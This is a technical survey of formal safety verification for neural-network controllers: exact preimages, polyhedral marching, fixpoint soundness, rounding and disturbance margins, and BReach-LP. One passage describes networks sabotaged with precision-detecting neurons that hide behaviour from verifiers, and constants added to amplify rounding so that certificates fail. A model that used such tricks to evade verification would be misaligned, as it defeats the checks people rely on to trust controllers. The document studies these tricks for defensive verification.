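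A two-dimensional slice can cover the whole state space if the plant has only two state variables. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied such a plant, an inverted pendulum whose next state is an affine function of its angle, its angular velocity and the network's command. This makes the closed loop piecewise affine, and they used its pieces to compute its reachable states forward in time. They also note that checking one step is enough if the set of starting states is safe and invariant. The same pieces would also work for the backward recursion, which they did not run.

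Matoba and Fleuret wanted to improve on the safety analysis in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). That analysis divides the possible encounters into small cells, uses a network verifier to find which advisories can occur in each cell, and follows the aircraft forward from cell to cell. A cell that straddles the boundary between two advisories receives both, so the analysis follows some encounters that can never happen. For encounters with three variables, Matoba and Fleuret estimated that at least 5.1% of cells straddle a boundary when each axis has 40 cells, and 1.0% when each has 200. Reducing the share fivefold therefore takes 125 times as many cells, and the remaining error can still compound over the steps of an encounter.

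Their alternative computes the exact preimage of each advisory under the network once, then propagates whole preimages forward through the aircraft dynamics. They plotted preimages for a fixed angle of approach and a network with 16 hidden neurons that agrees with the original decision table about 96% of the time. The same rules also cover convolution and average pooling, which are affine, and max pooling, which can be built from affine and ReLU layers.

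Forets and Schilling point to an earlier algorithm, published by Frédéric Maire in 1999, that passes polyhedra backward through a network to extract readable rules from it. Maire's work and its successors assumed bounded inputs, bounded activations or activation functions that reach every value. ReLU networks satisfy none of these assumptions in general, and Forets and Schilling extended the approach to cover them.

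The demonstrations use networks with two or three neurons per layer. One network learned the parabola x²/20 from 100 samples between −20 and 20. The preimage of the outputs from 100 to 105, which are well outside the training data, consists of the intervals from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the parabola itself, the correct inputs lie between 44.72 and 45.83 in magnitude. Testing the network at sample points would have found the two intervals only if some points fell inside them. The preimage of the outputs y ≤ 0 is empty, which proves that the network's output is positive everywhere.

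Exact preimages already take a lot of computation for slightly larger networks. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports exact preimages for nine aircraft networks with 21 hidden neurons each. These preimages consist of 131 polytopes (bounded polyhedra) on average. A method that computes an inner approximation with 12 polytopes was on average 564 times faster.

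### Why the backward pass creates pieces that no input reaches

The ReLU rule considers every pattern of a layer, including patterns that no input to the network can produce. In the two-variable loop, for example, the hidden neurons receive z1 = x1 and z2 = −x1. Working backward, the ReLU rule produces a piece for "both on" that covers a sizeable region of the (z1, z2) plane. This region shrinks to a line of states with no area only at the next affine step, where x1 and −x1 must both be non-negative and so x1 = 0.

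In a layer with 50 neurons, the rule can create 2^50 pieces, about 10^15, before the program determines which of them any input reaches. Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the pieces are empty in networks with many neurons per layer.

### Moving from region to region

Reachable Polyhedral Marching avoids these pieces by working directly in the space of inputs. Vincent and Schwager described it in 2020 and extended it to invariant sets in a longer version, which became a journal article in 2025.

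The algorithm starts from an arbitrary input x and records the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. While this pattern holds, the value entering each neuron is an affine function of x, so the neuron stays on or off as long as one linear inequality holds. Together, these inequalities define a polyhedron, the region of inputs that share the pattern. The algorithm then multiplies out the layers, with the rows of the off neurons set to zero, to get the affine function that the network computes on this polyhedron.

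Most of the inequalities are redundant. To test one, the program solves a linear program that maximizes its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum does not exceed the inequality's limit, the program deletes the inequality. A faster bounding-box check, run beforehand, finds up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. The remaining inequalities define the region's boundary.

Another region lies behind each wall. To find its pattern, the program flips the neurons that switch exactly at that wall. A neuron whose input is strictly positive or negative along the wall cannot switch just beyond it, because the input varies continuously. If a neuron in a later layer has zero input all along the wall, the program cannot simply flip it, because flipping an earlier neuron may change the formula for its input. The program queues each new pattern and continues until the queue is empty. It finds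 every region because the walls connect them all.

Computing a preimage takes little extra computation. In each region, the program finds the points that the affine rule maps into the target and keeps those inside the region. In the two-variable loop, suppose the target is the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. For x1 ≥ 0, the loop computes x1' = x2 and x2' = −0.5 · x1, so the preimage is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 1. For x1 ≤ 0, both neurons flip and the second formula becomes x2' = −0.25 · x1, so the preimage is −4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0, |x2| ≤ 1. Restricting the two pieces to |x1| ≤ 1, as the safety requirement demands, gives the original square, so the recursion has reached its fixpoint.

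### What an interrupted run is worth

Each piece that the marching algorithm finds is an exact part of the preimage, described in terms of the network's inputs. A program that processes one complete layer at a time has only sets in a hidden layer until it finishes, so it has nothing usable if it runs out of memory. Marching also needs less memory because it can write finished pieces to disk and keep only the patterns it has visited, each using one bit per neuron.

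Marching can settle a safety question early if it finds an unsafe piece. Vincent and Schwager tested four ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons, against the requirement that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Two of the networks violate it. Marching found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds for each, while the fastest layer-by-layer exact method took 6.66 and 5.45 seconds. The other two networks satisfy the requirement, so the program must search the whole input set. Marching took 19.72 and 31.92 seconds on these, and the layer-by-layer method took 9.35 and 17.28 seconds.

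Partial preimages are also safe to use when a set grows outwards from an invariant seed. Let L be an invariant set inside S, and let P be any part of S that the loop sends into L. Then the union of L and P is invariant, because the loop sends both into L. This holds even if the computation stopped before finding all the predecessors of L. By contrast, if the previous set in the shrinking recursion guaranteed safety for k steps, the pieces found in a partial round guarantee it for only k + 1.

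### Regions of attraction

The list of regions allows a systematic search for seeds. In a region where the loop computes Cx + d, a resting point must satisfy x = Cx + d. Vincent and Schwager solve this equation in every region and keep a solution if it is unique and lies in the region's interior. The resting point is stable if all eigenvalues of C are smaller than 1 in magnitude. A set grown from a seed around that point is a region of attraction, meaning the system converges to the point from every state in the set. Their test would miss the only resting point in the running example, because it lies on the wall between the two regions.

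Their network for the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 248 regions. To go back ten steps at once, they connect ten copies of it in a row, making a network with 33,946 regions. Computing the preimage took 16 minutes when they visited every region, and 1 minute when they visited only 2,735 of them.

The shortcut works because this network is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, so the preimage of a connected set is also connected. Once the program has found one region that contains part of the preimage, it can find the rest by continuing only through neighboring regions that also contain part of it.

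To show that a map is a homeomorphism, Vincent and Schwager compute the determinants of the upper-left blocks of size 1, 2 and so on in each region's matrix C. If the determinants of each size are non-zero and have the same sign in all regions, the map is a homeomorphism. They check this on the one-step network, and the conclusion carries over to any number of copies. Several of their trained networks passed, although they had not been trained to do so.

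A loop can fail this test and still be invertible. In the two-variable loop, the upper-left entry of both matrices is 0, so the test fails. But the loop is invertible, because x2 is the next value of x1, and x1 follows uniquely from the next value of x2. The loop passes if we list the two outputs in the opposite order, which does not affect invertibility. The running example, by contrast, is not invertible, because it sends every non-negative state to 0.

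The preimage of S under 50 connected copies of the network contains all states that lead into S at step 50, including any that leave S before then. In their first example, Vincent and Schwager trained a 12-neuron network to model a damped pendulum, connected 50 copies, and enumerated 2,781 regions in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. All starting angles between −90 and 90 degrees, with speeds up to 90 degrees per second, led back into the same range after 50 steps. This proves that the modeled pendulum is in the range at steps 50, 100, 150 and so on. Proving that it always stays there also requires checking the steps in between.

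### A pendulum with free commands and an aircraft on a taxiway

The control invariant set for the motor-driven pendulum took 10 hours to compute, although the learned model had only 217 regions. The model takes torque as an input, so each preimage contains pairs of a state and a torque. In every round, the recursion must project out the torque to find the states for which a suitable torque exists. A fixed controller determines the torque from the state, so the preimage contains only states and no projection is needed.

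In the middle piece of the final set, a suitable torque of at most 5 newton-metres in either direction can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down, but a trained controller might not apply that torque.

Vincent and Schwager's largest example is a fixed loop in which an aircraft steers along the centreline of a runway using a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. One network generates the camera image for a given state, a second computes the rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the next state. Connected, they form a single ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs.

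This network has 93,298 regions within 5 metres of the centreline and 15 degrees of heading error, and enumerating them took 44 hours. The loop is a homeomorphism with three resting points, two of them stable. Vincent and Schwager grew a region of attraction around each stable point for 51 steps, producing two regions that together consist of 13,805 polyhedra. They applied the one-step network repeatedly instead of chaining copies of it together, explored only connected preimages, and merged polyhedra after every step.

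They say earlier methods for finding regions of attraction of piecewise-affine systems had handled around 1,000 regions. They estimate that one alternative, which uses linear programming to search for a stability certificate, would have needed about 400,000 variables here.

### How the number of pieces grows

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N possible activation patterns, but far fewer occur. Vincent and Schwager cite N^n as a better estimate of how many occur, where n is the number of inputs. The table compares both figures with the number of regions they found in two-input networks.

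| Network | Neurons N | Possible patterns 2^N | N² | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 400 | 166 |
| Van der Pol, 1 step | 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, 10 steps | 400 | 2.6 × 10^120 | 160,000 | 33,946 |
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 600 | 4.1 × 10^180 | 360,000 | 2,781 |

Going from one van der Pol step to ten multiplies the number of neurons by 10 and the number of regions by 137, close to the factor of 100 predicted by the N² estimate. The pendulum has more neurons but far fewer regions, probably because its trajectories gather near the resting point and so cross few walls in the later copies of the network.

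Adding state variables increases computation far more than adding neurons, because n is the exponent. For 300 neurons, N^n is 90,000 with two inputs but 2.4 × 10^12 with five. Vincent and Schwager computed regions of attraction only for loops with two state variables. They also know of no way to estimate the number of regions accurately before enumerating them, so an engineer cannot tell in advance whether a run will take minutes or weeks.

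Repeated backward steps multiply the pieces even if the network is tiny. In the running example, the first step leaves S in two pieces, [−4/3, 0] and [0, 2]. If the program keeps them apart, each produces two pieces in the second step, one for "on" and one for "off". After k steps there are 2^k pieces, more than a million when k is 20, although their union is always a single interval. Merging the pieces after every step keeps the number at two.

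In higher dimensions, deciding which polyhedra can merge without changing their union itself takes a lot of computation. The fixpoint check does too, since a polyhedron may lie inside a union without lying inside any one member. For example, the interval [−1, 1] lies inside the union of [−4/3, 0] and [0, 2] but in neither piece alone.

In the taxiing loop, pulling all 13,805 polyhedra back one more step through all 93,298 regions would mean about 1.3 billion combinations, so it matters a great deal that the search can be restricted to connected sets. Hybrid zonotopes encode the neurons' on-off choices as binary variables instead of listing the pieces, so they grow only in proportion to the number of neurons that can switch, as *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Checking whether such a set is empty or contains another still requires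 a search over those choices.

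## When the fixpoint check is sound with inexact sets, numbers and models

The backward recursion K(k+1) = S ∩ f⁻¹(K(k)) proves permanent safety once a round removes no states. The original argument assumes exact sets, exact arithmetic and a plant that follows its equations exactly. In practice, programs replace complicated sets with simpler ones, computers round numbers, and real plants deviate from their models. The proof can still hold despite these errors if each one can only make the computed safe set smaller.

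### The rule for safe states

Suppose a program computes K(k+1) from K(k) as a subset, not necessarily all, of S ∩ f⁻¹(K(k)). If K(k) ⊆ K(k+1), then K(k) is an invariant set inside S.

To prove this, take any state x in K(k). By the test, x is also in K(k+1), and therefore in S ∩ f⁻¹(K(k)). So x is in S, and its next state f(x) is in K(k). Since this holds for every x in K(k), K(k) is an invariant set inside S.

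Unlike exact sets, inexact ones need not be nested, because one round can drop a state that the next round restores.

The proof uses only the last round, so a program may reach its candidate K(k) by sampling, rough rounding or guesswork, as long as it finishes with one sound backward step. If the user wants a k-step guarantee from an interrupted run, every round must be an inner approximation. Each computed set then lies inside the exact one, because shrinking a target never enlarges its preimage.

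Outer approximations of the safe states can only refute safety. If K(0) contains S, and each K(k+1) contains S ∩ f⁻¹(K(k)), then K(k) contains every state that stays safe for k steps, so a starting state outside K(k) must violate the requirement within k steps. K(k) may also contain unsafe states, so membership in it does not prove that a starting state is safe, even if the sets have stopped changing.

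### The rule for unsafe states

Many methods compute the dangerous states instead. Let U contain all states outside S, let B(0) contain U, and let each B(k+1) contain U ∪ f⁻¹(B(k)). If B(k+1) ⊆ B(k), then every state outside B(k) is permanently safe. Such a state is also outside B(k+1), so it is not in U and its next state is not in B(k). The same argument then applies to the next state.

This is the rule for safe states with every set replaced by its complement, so the approximation of the unsafe states must be an outer approximation. An inner approximation can still refute safety, because every state in it leads to a violation. Rober and colleagues point out that inner approximations of backprojection sets can also be used to guarantee that a system reaches a goal.

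### A false fixpoint

The running example, where f(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 1.5x for x < 0, shows what happens when the error is in the wrong direction. If we start from S = [−2, 2], each exact backward step multiplies the left end of the interval by 2/3. Suppose a program rounds the left end to a multiple of 0.5 after every step, either outward (enlarging the interval) or inward.

| Round | Exact left end | Rounded outward | Rounded inward |
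|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1.333 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.889 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.593 | −1, stops | 0 |
| 4 | −0.395 | | 0, stops |

With outward rounding, the program stops at [−1, 2], even though the state −1 leaves S in two steps. The backward step from [−1, 2] removes the states between −1 and −2/3, but rounding adds them back, so the two sets look equal.

A finer grid makes the problem harder to detect but doesn't remove it. With multiples of 0.001, the iteration with outward rounding stops at [−0.002, 2]. The state −0.002 takes 18 steps to leave S, so many simulations would be too short to show the failure.

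A suitable approximation can finish a proof that exact computation cannot. Here, inward rounding reaches the correct answer, [0, 2], after four rounds, although the exact recursion never stops. The rounded intervals can only shrink, and S contains only finitely many intervals with ends on the grid, so the rounded intervals must eventually stop changing.

### What inward rounding can lose

In the running example, the true boundary happens to lie on the grid. If the requirement allowed states only up to 1.9, rounding both ends inward would give [0, 1.5] and exclude the safe states above 1.5, which span less than one grid cell.

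The loss can also grow with every round. Suppose a loop turns its two-variable state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and S is the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. The maximal invariant set is an octagon, which the exact recursion finds after one cut. Suppose the program can store only squares with sides parallel to the axes. The preimage of such a square is the same square turned by 45 degrees, and the largest upright square that fits inside it has sides 0.71 times as long. After ten rounds the sides have shrunk to 1/32 of their original length, and the test never succeeds.

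Computing with more digits would not help. The loop preserves area, so an invariant rectangle would have to map exactly onto itself, but the loop turns the rectangle so that it is no longer upright. The program needs sets of a different shape. Its failure is still safe, because it leaves the question undecided and does not certify any unsafe state as safe.

### Every disturbance or some disturbance

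With a disturbance, a state x has a set F(x) of possible next states, and the word "preimage" becomes ambiguous. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish two meanings. A must-predecessor of a set A is a state from which every possible next state lies in A. A may-predecessor is a state from which at least one does. In symbols,

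Must(A) = {x : F(x) ⊆ A},

May(A) = {x : F(x) ∩ A is not empty}.

A state is not a must-predecessor of A exactly when some disturbance takes it outside A. So the complement of Must(A) is May of the complement of A, and each operation can be computed from the other. The recursion for safe states needs must-predecessors and inner approximations, while the recursion for unsafe states needs may-predecessors and outer approximations. Akinwande and colleagues use the same pairing over a finite number of steps to show that a system reaches a goal and avoids an obstacle.

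Let the next state in the running example be f(x) + w, where w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Trimming each target by 0.1 before taking the preimage, as for the larger disturbance of 0.25 earlier, moves the left end from −2 through

−1.267, −0.778, −0.452, −0.235, −0.090.

The sixth step would require f(x) to be at least 0.01, which is impossible, so K(6) is empty and no starting state is safe.

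If the check used may-predecessors instead of must-predecessors, the left end would approach −0.2 and the set would never become empty. The resulting interval [−0.2, 2] contains the states that *could* stay in S if every disturbance were favourable. For example, the loop maps −0.2 to −0.3, and a disturbance of +0.1 brings the state back to −0.2.

Making the disturbance smaller only delays the round at which the safe set becomes empty. If w is limited to one millionth, this happens at round 35. The state 0 lies on the edge of [0, 2], and any push below it starts a runaway. The proof of permanent safety in this example is therefore correct, but its guarantee could not hold for any physical version of the system.

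Disturbances also give a convenient way to handle approximate maps. If the exact next state f(x) always lies in a larger set F(x), then

Must(A) ⊆ f⁻¹(A) ⊆ May(A).

Rober and colleagues replace a network by affine lower and upper bounds on its output. The inner approximation of the backprojection set contains the states from which *every* command between the bounds leads into the target, and the outer approximation contains those from which *some* command does. Sensor, rounding and modelling errors can be handled the same way once their size has a proven bound.

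### Leaving the analysed region and coming back

Backward methods often search only a bounded region D. Rober and colleagues assume their region contains all possible previous states. Without this restriction, implausible states such as very high speeds would make the backprojection sets much larger. For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues clip the dynamics to enforce the physical limits. Akinwande and colleagues assume their operating domain contains the states in which they expect the system to remain. A proof can also use bounds on a network's output only within the region where those bounds are stated to hold.

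If D contains S, a trajectory that leaves D has already violated the requirement, and the recursion for safe states accounts for this. A search confined to D can give a wrong answer when the unsafe set is a small obstacle inside D. Consider the loop f(x) = 4 − 0.5|x|, which a network with two hidden neurons can compute, with D = [−3, 3] and an obstacle from 1.9 to 2.1. The states that enter the obstacle in one step have |x| between 3.8 and 4.2, all outside D. The search therefore finds no predecessors, stops immediately, and wrongly classifies the rest of D as safe. From 0, for example, the system moves to 4, which is outside D, and then to 2, which is inside the obstacle.

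One remedy is to count leaving D as a violation. The recursion then stops after one cut, and its safe set is the states from −3 to −2 and those above 2.1, up to 3. The other remedy is to prove that D is invariant. The interval [−3, 3] is not invariant, but [−4, 4] is, because f maps it into [2, 4]. Searching the larger region shows that a state leads into the obstacle if |x| is at least 3.8 or at most 0.4.

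The choice of remedy affects which states are certified. The first remedy rejects the starting state 1 because its next state is 3.5. The second accepts it because the trajectory continues to 2.25 and 2.875 and never meets the obstacle.

### Comparing two unions of polyhedra

The test K(k) ⊆ K(k+1) usually involves unions of many polyhedra. Checking whether a polyhedron P lies inside a single polyhedron {x : Hx ≤ h} is easy. For each inequality, one linear program finds the maximum of the left-hand side over P, which must not exceed the right-hand side.

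Now let the larger set be a union of polyhedra Q1, …, QN. A point of P lies outside the union if it violates at least one inequality of *every* Qi. A direct search for such a point must try every way of picking one inequality from each Qi. For ten squares in the plane, there are 4^10 combinations, about a million. A good program skips squares that do not touch P and drops a partial combination once no point of P can satisfy it, but the worst case remains exponential.

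A fast test for whether a union of boxes contains a given box would also solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. That problem is to decide whether any true-or-false assignment makes a logical formula true, where the formula joins several clauses with "and" and each clause joins a few variables or their negations with "or". The assignments correspond to the corners of a cube with one dimension per variable, and each clause is false on a box-shaped part of the cube. These boxes cover the whole cube exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

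A faster test requires every polyhedron in K(k) to lie inside a *single* member of K(k+1). It never accepts a false fixpoint, but it can miss a real one, because a polyhedron may lie across two members. The final sets in Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft example had 13,805 polyhedra, so even this test would have to check up to about 190 million pairs.

Checking whether one box contains another takes only two comparisons per state variable, so boxes are attractive despite the losses described above. The checks still add up, and Akinwande and colleagues list frequent containment checks among the most significant limitations of one of their algorithms for rectangular inner sets.

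### Rounding inside the verifier

The program that computes the sets also rounds. Linear-programming solvers normally allow constraints to be violated by up to a small tolerance, and a tolerance in the containment test has the same effect as outward rounding.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors matter in practice. They searched for inputs that contradict a verifier's results for a trained network, and built networks on which another verifier gives wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

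Exact rational arithmetic removes the verifier's own rounding errors, but it is slow. Interval arithmetic is faster. It stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounds them outward, so the true value always lies between them. The program then uses whichever bound makes the safe set smaller. Since the soundness proof depends only on the last iteration, the program needs exact or interval arithmetic only there and can use ordinary arithmetic for all earlier iterations.

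### Rounding inside the controller

Even a perfect verifier proves results about a network that uses exact real arithmetic. The deployed controller typically uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation.

Rounding in the controller is enough to break the guarantee in the running example. Suppose the controller computes with standard 32-bit numbers and the state is 1.5 + 2^−22, about 1.50000024. The correct command is about −2.25000036, but the format cannot represent it exactly, so the controller returns about −2.25000048. The physical plant does not round, so the next state is about −0.00000012 instead of 0. From then on the command is 0, and the state's magnitude grows by half at every step until the state leaves S at step 43. The starting state lies well inside [0, 2], which an exact proof had certified.

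The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to hide behaviour from verifiers by adding neurons that detect the order or precision of the device's arithmetic to a network that classifies handwritten digits. On the same graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour in the version that detects numerical precision.

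These networks were sabotaged, so the result does not show that ordinary controllers behave this way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both ordinary and sabotaged networks, using certificates that small changes to an image cannot alter a network's classification. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, which are far too small to matter. He then added a huge constant to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This hardly changes the network in real arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors about a million times. At the normal size of change, he then refuted, with a search, 24 of 9,549 certificates for the digit classifier and 7.9% of those for a harder image task.

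A verifier that reasons in real arithmetic cannot distinguish the two kinds of network, so a safety proof needs more than the observation that rounding errors are usually tiny. Murray's remedy is to prove that the floating-point and real outputs differ by at most a fixed bound over a whole region of inputs, and that no number overflows. For a controller, this bound limits the error in the command, which the recursion can treat as a disturbance.

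Existing tools can compute such bounds for ordinary control code. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) reports worst-case rounding errors of 0.146 for a controller at 16 bits and 0.0000174 at 32 bits. Computing these figures requires known input ranges, and they exclude the rounding of the inputs. An invariant set can supply the ranges, and a separate sensor-error term can cover the input rounding.

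For a neural network, Szász and colleagues expect bounds to hold if the verifier follows the device's fixed order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the device can change the order from run to run, the proof must cover every possible order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead examines how to verify the program code itself. It gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes hardware that computes with real numbers to any precision needed, so the original proof would apply directly.

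### Controllers with room for error

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, account for rounding, sensor and actuator errors when proving that a system always stays safe. They treat these errors as an opponent's moves and require the controller to keep the system safe against all of them. Their method starts from an engineer's existing safety proof for a general control rule, then checks that the network's commands obey the rule despite the errors.

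Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. Once per control cycle of length T, it chooses a speed v towards the wall. If it can only move forward or stand still, any speed with Tv ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic. But once the robot touches the wall, the smallest forward error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because a succession of small errors can still carry the robot into the wall. As in the running example, the safe set disappears under any disturbance.

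The remedy is to let the robot reverse. Teuber and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind tolerates speed errors of up to half the maximum speed. They also analyse a specific controller with T = 1 and

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which is safe only if there are no errors. With M = 9.5, it reverses at speed 0.5 when it touches the wall. If the sensor then reads a distance of 0.25 and the motor adds 0.25 to the speed, the controller commands a speed of about −0.256 and the robot moves at about −0.006, still away from the wall. The team proves that this version is safe for all sensor and speed errors of up to 0.25 each.

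Such a margin can also let the controller run on less powerful hardware. A 32-bit implementation of this controller has a rounding error of at most 0.00000537 and takes 68 machine cycles. Since the proof allows an error of up to 0.25, a version with at most 17 bits is enough and takes 30 cycles.

In a larger case study on adaptive cruise control, the existing control rule had no margin for error because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and verified a network with 256 ReLU neurons for acceleration errors of up to 1.0. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.02 minutes without errors.

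A network that chooses between a few fixed commands needs a different calculation, because near the boundary between two choices, a small error in the network's scores can change the command from full braking to full acceleration. The proof must show that every command the network could choose at a state, given the possible errors, is safe there. Teuber and colleagues did this for a cruise controller with three possible accelerations, allowing errors of up to 0.01.

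### Sensors, sampling and the plant model

If the sensor reports x + e instead of x, the next state is p(x, π(x + e)). The backward step must keep only the states that lead into the target for every possible e. A simpler calculation uses a bound L on how much the command can change per unit change in the reading, so a sensor error of size ε changes the command by at most Lε. The bound must also hold for readings slightly outside the safe set, since an erroneous reading can fall there.

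Some sensor noise, such as noise that follows the usual bell-curve model, has no maximum size, so no finite margin covers it completely and safety can only be guaranteed with some probability. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces an optimisation-based controller with a faster neural network and proves a bound on the difference between the two, which allows the original controller's safety margin to absorb the network's errors. This guarantee also becomes probabilistic when the disturbances are random.

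A check at sampling instants needs a margin around S to rule out violations between them. For example, an undamped oscillator whose period equals the sampling interval is in the same state at every sample. Its sampled map is therefore f(x) = x and every set is invariant, although the oscillator may swing far past its limit between samples. Song and colleagues derive the margin from the invariant set, which limits the controller's inputs and hence its commands. These commands limit how far the plant can move before the next reading. They suggest that, empirically, the margin can be left out for sufficiently short intervals. The margin shrinks towards zero as the interval shrinks, but a proof needs it at any positive interval. Alternatively, one can reason about the continuous motion directly, as Teuber and colleagues do for the robot. Their proof covers all moments in a control cycle of at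 most T seconds.

Errors in the plant model make the true next state differ from the predicted one. If the difference is at most δ for all states in S and all commands the controller might give, the recursion can treat it as a disturbance of size δ. For a plant with known equations, such a bound can be derived mathematically. Rober and colleagues enclose nonlinear equations between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds, which then contain every true next state. For a model fitted to measurements, such as a second network trained to imitate the plant, δ can be estimated from the data but not proven, so the safety proof has to assume that the estimate holds.

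A single margin can cover all these errors together. The two-variable loop has x1' = x2 and x2' = u, where the controller computes u = −0.5 · ReLU(x1) + 0.25 · ReLU(−x1), and the requirement is |x1| ≤ 1. If x1 can drift by 0.05 between samples, its sampled values must satisfy |x1| ≤ 0.95. Without errors, from any state in the box |x1| ≤ 0.95, |x2| ≤ 0.85, the next x1 is at most 0.85 in magnitude, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The next x2 lies between −0.475 and about 0.24, which leaves a margin of 0.375.

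| Source of error | Assumed bound | Effect on next x1 | Effect on next x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading of x1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rounding in the network | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Actuator | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Plant model | 0.05 per variable | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.05 | 0.151 |
| Available | | 0.1 | 0.375 |

The total errors fit within the margins, so the box is invariant for the real system as long as the assumed bounds hold. In the running example, [0, 2] has no margin for error at 0. Better sensors or more bits would not create one, but a different controller would. If u = −1.5x is also used for negative states, every state moves to 0, and all of S remains safe under disturbances of up to 2.

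## Bounding the states that lead to a violation, 2021 to 2022

The exact methods list every piece of a preimage, which took 44 hours for the taxiing aircraft. In 2021 and 2022 several groups developed an approach that needs less computation. It computes a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every state from which the controller drives the plant into an unsafe set. States outside the shape are safe for the number of steps covered. Because this outer approximation usually contains some safe states too, the method can raise false alarms, but it never certifies an unsafe state as safe.

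### Inner sets prove arrival, not avoidance

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) mainly covers forward analysis but also presents a backward algorithm, which computes states that the network is guaranteed to drive into a given target set. The algorithm bounds the network's command from above and below, and keeps a state only if every command between the bounds leads into the target.

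The result is an inner approximation of the backprojection set. It can prove that the system reaches a goal but not that it avoids an obstacle, because loose bounds can leave out states that lead to a collision.

### BReach-LP step by step

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, reversed the condition. Their algorithm, BReach-LP, keeps a state if *some* command between the bounds drives it into the target. The true command always lies between the bounds, so the algorithm keeps every state that the controller drives into the target. It requires a linear plant, with next state Ax + Bu + c, and a convex target.

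There is a circularity to get around first. Affine bounds on a network hold only over a stated region of inputs, and the region of interest here is the unknown set itself. BReach-LP starts by ignoring the network:

1. It finds a box around all states from which any command within the actuator's limits leads into the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable, one for its smallest value and one for its largest.
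2. It relaxes the network over this box. An existing verifier called CROWN replaces each activation function by a straight line above it and one below it, and combines these lines into affine bounds on the command.
3. It solves the linear programs again, now allowing only commands between the affine bounds. The answer is a smaller box that still contains the whole backprojection set.

In the running example, the plant's next state is 1.5x + u, the controller returns u = −1.5 · ReLU(x), and commands must lie between −3 and 3. The target is the interval from −3 to −2, just below the permitted range of states. The states that enter it in one step are exactly those from −2 to −4/3.

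The first step of BReach-LP gives the interval from −4 to 2/3. Over this interval, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and the line (x + 4)/7, which equals ReLU(x) at both ends. The command therefore lies between −(3/14)(x + 4) and 0. Some command in this range leads into the target when x is between −2 and −8/9, so that is the final interval. It contains all the dangerous states and some others, such as −1, which moves to −1.5, outside the target.

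If *every* command in the range had to lead into the target, the interval would instead run from −5/3 to −4/3. That omits −1.8, which moves to −2.7. Using this inner set for avoidance would therefore certify a state that violates the requirement at the next step.

The program can get a tighter bound by splitting the first box into pieces and relaxing the network over each piece separately. For a fixed number of pieces, the number of linear programs grows in proportion to the number of state variables. But a uniform grid with five divisions per variable has 25 pieces for two variables and 15,625 for six.

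### Errors that build up over several steps

To go back another step, BReach-LP uses the box it has just found as the next target. It then includes states that lead anywhere into that box, even to parts from which the system never reaches the original target. In the running example, the two-step interval runs from −1.333 to 0.565, while the true one ends at −0.889. The computed interval now contains the permanently safe state 0.5.

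Rober and colleagues reduce this error with a second pass, called ReBReach-LP. It relaxes the network again over the boxes from the first pass, which are smaller than the regions used before. It also requires each state to pass through all the later boxes and end in the original target, with a permitted command at every step. In the running example, the neuron is off throughout the one-step interval, so the new bounds there are exact. The two-step interval shrinks and now runs from −1.333 to −0.701, so it no longer contains 0.5.

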